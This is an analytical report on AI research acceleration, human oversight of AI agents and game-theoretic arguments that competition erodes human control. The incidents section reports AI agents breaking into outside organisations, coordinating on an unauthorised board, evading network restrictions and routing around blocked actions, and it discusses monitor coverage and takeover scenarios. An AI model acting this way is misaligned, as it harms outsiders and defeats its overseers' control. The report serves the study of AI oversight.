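Rapid progress doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a company could pass the threshold before any acceleration became visible.

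### Experiments that can't be hurried

Suppose a researcher needs a week to code an idea and three weeks to test it on the company's chips. An agent that writes the code in an hour cuts the total from four weeks to about three. Agents can also test more ideas at once, but only if the company has enough chips to run the tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

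Agents might get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic compared its staff's decisions about AI research with those of Mythos Preview. The model did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Improvement can also stall when AI helps with only part of a process. If training a model has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI reduces one of them to almost none, the whole run still needs about half as much computing as before. Some parts also have limited room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth in spurts, and think AI may improve faster at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, than at everything else.

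### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with its staff. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Zvi that quotes the findings at length, reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

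METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the increase to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

The doubling may be an overestimate, because Anthropic's test scores mostly measure tasks with easily checked answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it might show other companies how to go faster.

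METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It has contradicted Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, it said Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

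Anthropic's staff reported a far bigger effect. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If productivity really did double, and the new model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5, the gain would meet Cunningham's condition.

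METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If staff had become 12 times as productive while progress only doubled, the pace of progress would have to depend mostly on something other than their own work, such as waiting for experiments.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold in its safety policy at which AI doubles the pace of progress. It based this on the models it expected to build, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, the company had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably didn't meet the threshold. Anthropic had planned to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all its internal AI development by the time it met the threshold, according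 to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this. It also found that AI was still mostly assisting researchers. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

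### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delegation of AI research into carrying out the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The companies' own figures suggest that they have handed these over to AI at very different speeds.

| Part of the research | Companies' latest figures | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Claude writes over 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its software and "leads" 26% of its research; OpenAI's agents do 5.7 workdays for each human one | set the task, supervise, approve the result |
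| Safety review | people read about 50 records of agents' activity a week at Anthropic, out of perhaps 50 to 100 million | check some of what automatic monitors flag |
| Decisions | no figure | set priorities, authorise large training runs and releases |

The share of code doesn't show who decided what the code should do. OpenAI's figure of 5.7 measures how much agents work, including work that may produce nothing useful. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such counts can reward quantity over quality.

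The 26% comes from ratings that Anthropic's own models made on a scale from no use of AI to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If the models overcounted human involvement, as Claude sometimes did in the company's study of agent autonomy, 26% is too low. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any kind of research work it measured.

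Pistillo and colleagues claim in their summary that the rise to 26% means companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and decisions about release. That doesn't follow, because people still approve the results of work Claude leads. Later in the same report, they say people still control these decisions.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million records. People read about 50 of the flagged records, so they see at most one in a million of all records and one in 2,000 of those flagged. OpenAI's reports imply that monitors pass between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions to a person.

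These figures cover checks for dangerous behaviour, not employees reading their own agents' work, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform. A low rate could be safe if the monitors reliably picked out the cases that matter. But Anthropic hasn't tested its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting faults and counting how many get past both monitors and people, much as American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' displays.

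People still make the big decisions, but agents have begun to take over smaller ones. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the company said choosing the overall direction was the only meaningful thing a person did. Anthropic has said it may require human approval of certain decisions as agents do more, but it has not said which ones.

Human approval may also mean less than it seems to. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear.

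### Whether companies have to hand over the rest

Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition will eventually remove people altogether. They cite Amdahl's law and the 80% of session time that Anthropic's agents spend waiting for people.

The argument holds up well for routine work. Review is mainly limited by how much people can read. At one minute per record, Anthropic would need 20,000 to 40,000 full-time readers to review all its records, even if it had no competitors.

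Large training runs and releases are rare enough for people to consider every one. Suppose a new model takes 60 days, including three that people spend deciding whether to go ahead. Removing those three days would save 5% of the time. If the other work took only six days, the decision would take up a third of the total, and the temptation to hand it over to AI would be much greater. But the other work can't shrink that far while experiments and training runs occupy chips for weeks.

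A wrong decision could also be extremely harmful. A faulty agent that helps to train and test its successor could pass on the fault and hide it from the people checking. Three days of human judgement would be worth the delay if they made such a failure much less likely, but they would achieve little if people simply accepted the agents' advice.

A recent Anthropic rule helps show how much caution slows research. The company now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. The company loses about a day and a half of progress if the new model would speed up research by 10%, and 14 days if it would double the pace. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so this delay could recur every month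 or two.

Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. At a 10% speed-up, a company that waited 90 days would lose nine days of progress. If its speed doubled, it would lose 90 days, which could be the leader's whole advantage. Anthropic imposes a 14-day wait on itself but asks for 60 to 90 days by law, which suggests that competition limits how long it will wait alone. Its rivals have kept going. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

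Competition therefore shortens the time people take, but it hasn't yet made companies give up the decision. Pistillo and colleagues say that companies expect the handover to be complete between 2027 and 2028, which goes further than the evidence they cite. In a blog post, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. OpenAI said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both statements are about what AI will be able to do, and a company with such a system could still require people to approve what it builds.

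### The incidents of 2026

During a security test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Pistillo and colleagues also list reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies, that a Meta system hacked another, and that OpenAI's agents interfered with US government websites.

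In practice, these agents could do far more than their makers intended. Nobody had allowed them to attack outsiders on the grounds that a decision was too urgent for a person to make.

Speed did matter in stopping AI agents. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the training run. Software could have paused the run at once. A false alarm would have been expensive but not dangerous, as with a reactor shutdown. Pistillo and colleagues say that some monitors block agents automatically, but generally only one action at a time, so the agents can look for another way to do what was blocked.

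### What the companies stopped

| When | What the company stopped | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | the attack on Hugging Face and concern about its next model's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic: outside security tests and some riskier kinds of training, for several weeks | break-ins by its own models |
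| September | OpenAI: all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | the agent that contacted an outside chatbot |
| September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authority |
| November | Anthropic: training of its next model for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | by its own account, no incident |

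The companies announced most of these steps themselves. Reuters reported the shelved release, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic now plans to start training its next model in January 2027, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work. It has paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work for weeks while rivals carry on. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. Companies do not always wait for harm before they act, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests and Anthropic says no incident caused its latest delay. But all of these steps came after the July break-ins, so they are weak evidence that companies would have acted without the break-ins.

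The pauses also did little to reverse delegation. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May and more than 90% by November. A company can postpone one training run while its agents keep working on everything else. Anthropic's 14-day rule temporarily withdraws some authority, but only from new models.

OpenAI's September pause was the broadest, covering nearly all tool use by its most capable models. It was probably short, since Zvi's *AI #195* reports that the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by 19 November. If agents write nine tenths of a company's code, switching them all off for months would stop most of its work, unless it still had enough people who could take over.

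## Whether competition forces people to give up control

AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, but many writers on AI risk doubt that such restraint can last. They expect competition to push companies and armies into removing people from decisions, even when everyone involved would rather keep them. The argument has four premises:

1. Removing people makes an organisation faster.
2. Faster organisations beat slower ones.
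3. Losing to a rival is worse than the added risk of an accident.
4. Rivals can't agree to hold back, or can't trust each other to keep the agreement.

If all four premises hold, even a careful company will give up control, because it expects to lose to its competitors otherwise.

### Two companies and the cost of an accident

Suppose two companies compete for business worth 20 points. Each can keep human approval of its machines' decisions or drop it. If both make the same choice, they get 10 points each. If only one drops approval, it is faster and wins 16, leaving 4 for the other. A company that drops approval also loses 3 points on average to accidents.

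| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 13 |
| A drops approval | A 13, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

A earns 3 points more by dropping approval, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 7, although both would prefer to keep it and earn 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, uses the same structure for two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons.

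Now raise the accident cost from 3 to 8 and leave everything else alone.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 8 |
| A drops approval | A 8, B 4 | A 2, B 2 |

Each company now earns 2 points more by keeping approval, whatever the other does. In either table, a company that drops approval gains 6 points of business, so it comes out ahead only if its own accident costs are below 6.

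Accidents may do the same total damage in both tables. If they do 8 points of damage but 5 of those fall on customers or passers-by, the company loses only 3, so the first table applies.

The first table also assumes that B's choice doesn't depend on A's. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when countries compete to build very capable AI, racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If B copies A within a week, A earns 13 for a week and 7 from then on, which is worse than 10 unless that week's lead is worth a great deal.

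In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. They paired participants and analysed 338 people's choices. In each round, a safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

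Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. The opponent's last move mattered more. The odds that a player would make an unsafe move were roughly 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just made one. This suggests that making accidents more harmful may change behaviour less than the tables imply, at least while people see a rival taking risks.

The researchers found the effect of the opponent's moves in exploratory analyses, after their planned tests showed nothing. The evidence for the finding in their title is weaker. Being ahead made players play more safely, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Players who were behind also had a good reason to gamble, because the setback applied only to those who won or tied.

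### How a rival shortens the deadline

In the tables, being faster simply wins business. But one company's speed also changes how much time the other has.

Suppose two suppliers compete for orders, and customers accept the first reasonable quote. Each supplier takes an hour, give or take half an hour, to prepare a quote, and a manager takes another 10 minutes to approve it. Those 10 minutes rarely decide who wins. Then one supplier buys software that prepares a quote in a minute. Its quotes now go out after 11 minutes, so its rival has 11 minutes to respond instead of about 70.

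The rival buys the same software, and each supplier again wins half the orders. But approval now takes 10 of the 11 minutes, so the first supplier to drop it will win almost every order.

The same thing can happen in war. If an army can hit a gun five minutes after spotting it, the gunners have five minutes to move. If the army cuts that to two minutes, the gunners may not have time to ask permission to move.

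Competition stops shortening deadlines when something other than a rival sets them. In a reactor, for example, physics determines how fast a response must be. A customer can also set the deadline. If the customer compares all the quotes at five o'clock, a supplier gains nothing by answering at noon instead of four.

### Arguments that control will slip away

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside apply the argument to armies and companies in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). In their fictional account of a future war, new weapons leave leaders so little time to respond that they gradually let AI systems retaliate without approval. The leaders would prefer that every country automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. One day a system wrongly detects an attack and strikes back, and the other side's systems retaliate before anyone understands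 what has gone wrong.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also explain why leaders might knowingly take such a risk. In their example, leaders believe that automating their weapons brings a 10% chance of human extinction, while refusing brings a 99% chance of losing a war. If automation removed all risk of defeat, automating would make sense to leaders who thought extinction was less than about ten times as bad as losing.

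That result relies heavily on the 99% figure. If refusing to automate raised the chance of defeat only from 50% to 60%, the same gamble would make sense only to someone who thought extinction was no worse than defeat. Whether the gamble makes sense therefore depends largely on how much speed improves a country's chances of winning, and the war in Ukraine suggests that faster targeting wins exchanges of fire more often than it wins campaigns.

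Hendrycks and his co-authors compare competition between companies to natural selection. An AI system that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught breaking it, so the second may make more money and spread.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagines how competition might lead people to lose control in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, companies adopt software that does most of a manager's job. The most automated companies work faster and can handle more deals, so the others have to automate too. The automated companies begin trading mainly with one another and stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow. Regulators can no longer follow what the companies are doing. By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't match their own, they depend on the companies too much to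 shut them down.

In one version of Critch's story, the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves to keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next. He therefore thinks that fixing or closing a single company would not be enough to prevent it.

But Critch's ending requires a failure to control the software's goals as well as a race. A company with no human staff could still work for its shareholders and obey the law. His companies become dangerous because their software learned its goals from whatever had made money in the past, and nobody can tell what those goals are.

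Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to culture and government. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that let AI make decisions about investment and supplies. As AI replaces workers, people lose wages and, as a result, much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes from AI companies needs its citizens less and so has less reason to listen to them. The companies can also use their profits to lobby against laws that would protect human workers.

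Speed is only part of the pressure to give up control. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that a company can copy an AI system instead of training a new employee for years, and that the system works without rest. If they are right, a company might drop human approval to save wages even if it gained no time, and slowing the systems down wouldn't solve the problem.

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that close oversight will make companies uncompetitive, which is hard to test while most companies still use AI alongside people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress might not continue if people's loss of influence led to wars, strikes or broken supply chains.

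AI Impacts sets out an argument that people could lose control even without competition. If events move too fast for people to notice problems and choose a response, nobody will be directing what happens, and the future is likely to be bad.

AI Impacts distinguishes four kinds of speedup. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may arrive faster than earlier technologies did, AI may invent other technologies such as weapons faster, and society may change faster as a result. Only the first is about reaction time; in the other three, people could have a week to consider every decision and still fall behind, because the rules they wrote last year no longer fit current conditions.

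It also lists the objection that AI should help people detect and respond to dangers faster, so they may not fall behind. Another objection is that it is unclear how much humanity's survival so far has depended on anyone steering deliberately.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor disagree

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first two premises for most activities. They think that people's slow reactions rarely matter and that narrow tools can handle exceptions such as reactor control. They also expect companies to keep control of AI for commercial reasons, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using.

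Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for the commercial claim is self-driving cars. Waymo was the most cautious of the four companies they compare, and it had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and did worse on safety, and its owner decided to close it. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety helped cause these failures. Klarna's return to hiring people for customer service also fits their view.

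But four companies are a small sample, and Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator took away its licence, rather than because of market pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often raced to cut safety when someone else paid for the accidents, for example in mining, meatpacking and steamboats. They think regulation can end such races by making companies pay. In the first payoff table, this would mean raising the accident cost of 3 until there was no gain from dropping approval.

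Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person has to approve every action, in most cases either the person will start approving actions without really checking them or a less safe competitor will win. They don't regard this as losing control, because people can still audit a system, monitor it, limit what it can reach and make its actions reversible. Kulveit and colleagues also expect approval of every action to lose out, but Narayanan and Kapoor think other kinds of oversight will survive competition.

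Their essay excludes military AI, which they say needs a deeper analysis. This is a large exception, because an enemy can deliberately shorten a deadline. The essay is therefore not evidence that armies will keep people in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor used the same view of human ability to predict that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

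Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting still holds, but it may not last. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public and are about 20% behind the best human forecasters. It extrapolates that they will catch up around the middle of 2027. To disprove the prediction, AI would have to do clearly better than trained people who could work in teams and use simple software.

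The persuasion prediction is harder to judge. In a controlled study published in 2025, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, whereas the prediction is about persuading them to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar objection to some earlier tests.

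If both predictions are wrong, speed will matter no more than before. But companies will have another reason to let AI forecast demand or negotiate with suppliers, because it will do these things better than their staff.

### People who also have AI

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions how much faster or better a machine working alone would be. She argues that it should be compared with a person who has the latest AI tools, not with an unaided person. An AI system making pictures by itself in 2022 would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using an image generator in 2022.

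This changes the other important number in the payoff table. Suppose good tools let a company that keeps human approval win 8 points of business instead of 4 against a rival that has dropped it. The rival then wins 12 instead of 16.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 10, B 10 | A 8, B 9 |
| A drops approval | A 9, B 8 | A 7, B 7 |

A company that drops approval now gains only 2 points of business and loses 3 to accidents, so both companies do better by keeping approval, even though accidents are no more harmful than before.

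Grace adds that an employer who can't tell what an AI system will do has a reason to prefer a person with tools, even if the system works slightly better. A smaller gap between the two would also make it easier for governments to protect human involvement, for instance with subsidies.

She makes an exception for rapid interaction with people and for strategic situations that change quickly. Similarly, people who can multiply in their heads have an advantage when comparing prices in a shop, because reaching for a calculator takes longer than it is worth. But the few seconds it takes to use one don't matter when they are choosing a mortgage.

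The delay from using AI as a tool, with a human reviewing its work, may matter in more cases now than it did in 2022. The delay matters little when it is short compared with the task, but AI agents have made many tasks much shorter, so human review takes up a larger share of the time. Even then, the delay matters only if somebody needs the result sooner.

### Four premises, four cases

Each premise holds in some places and fails in others, as cases from earlier in this report show.

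| Premise | Case |
|---|---|
| Removing people brings speed | At Anthropic, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for people, so removing people would save time wherever the agents could manage without their answers. |
| Speed beats rivals | In Brown and MacKay's model of online shops, a slow shop can earn more by staying slow than by matching a fast rival. |
| Losing is worse than the added risk | Nuclear-armed states still leave the decision to launch to people, because a mistaken launch would be worse than a late one. |
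| Rivals cannot agree to hold back | Bidders on Amazon had no need to agree not to bid in the last seconds, because its rule for ending auctions made late bidding pointless. |

The argument works only if all four premises hold in the same activity. They probably do in high-frequency trading, where firms stopped having people approve individual orders long ago. Yet people at those firms still choose the strategies and set the limits on losses. Competition gave the firms a strong reason to make that change, but much less reason to let a program decide what business they should be in.

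### Changing the payoffs

The tables suggest two ways to keep people involved without asking anyone to accept a loss. One is to reduce what a company gains by being faster, as batch auctions would do for share trading. The other is to make a company that stops requiring human approval bear more of the cost.

Liability does this by making a company pay for the harm it causes. If accidents do 8 points of damage on average and the company has to pay for all of it, the first table becomes the second. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the 8 points come from a 1% chance of an accident that does 800 points of damage. A company worth 300 would go bankrupt after paying 300, so its expected loss is only 3, and it will still drop approval. Compulsory insurance could fix this, because the insurer would charge for the full risk every year.

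Courts also have to know who caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this is fairly easy after a car crash and very hard with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much damage the recommendation algorithms do. In Critch's story, lawsuits against the automated companies fail partly because their goods are so cheap that nobody can show consumers have suffered.

Licensing can work before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a company that drops approval expects to lose 3 points in accidents and also faces a 25% chance that an inspector will notice and take away a licence worth 20. The licence risk adds an expected loss of 5, for a total of 8, which again makes keeping approval the better choice. The inspector must be able to tell whether people are really reviewing decisions, since a company could keep a reviewer who approves everything within a second.

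A country that licenses AI strictly may worry about losing business to one that doesn't. In one version of Critch's story, countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried, because accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race as nuclear weapons did, and which many countries restricted after a public backlash. The comparison works for a faulty hospital program, which mainly harms patients at home, but not for an AI system that attacks computers abroad.

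Agreements matter most when a disaster would hurt both rivals, whoever caused it. In an example with the original split of business, each company loses 7 points on average from a shared risk if one or both stop requiring approval.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 10, B 10 | A −3, B 9 |
| A drops approval | A 9, B −3 | A 3, B 3 |

Now each company wants to do whatever the other does. If B keeps approval, A earns 10 by keeping it and 9 by dropping it. If B drops approval, A is exposed to the disaster anyway and may as well compete for the business. With a shared cost of d, A should keep approval only if it thinks the probability that B will do so is greater than

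$$q=\frac{6}{d}$$

That is about 86% when d is 7 and 50% when d is 12. A more frightening disaster makes cooperation easier, but never makes it worthwhile to hold back when a rival is certain to continue.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of two companies developing a dangerous technology. While the risk is low, each company keeps developing it regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

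In the model, whether the companies stop in time depends on how quickly each can see what the other is doing. If each can see at once when the other stops, both stop before the risk gets much too high, even without a formal agreement, because a company that stops knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop as well. If they find out slowly, both may continue until there is a disaster.

Two companies also race to disaster if each suspects strongly enough that the other would never stop. When they trust each other moderately, better monitoring can make things worse, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

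Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know how large the risk is and that neither can restart after stopping. Real companies disagree about the risk and can resume training, so an agreement between them would probably be harder to keep.

An agreement to keep human approval would be even harder to check. Large training runs need data centres that outsiders can see, and a company that stops releasing models can't easily hide it. But a weapon that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and converting one into the other may only require changing a software setting. Inspectors would need access to the software and to records of how people had used it, and armies are especially unlikely to give their enemies that access.
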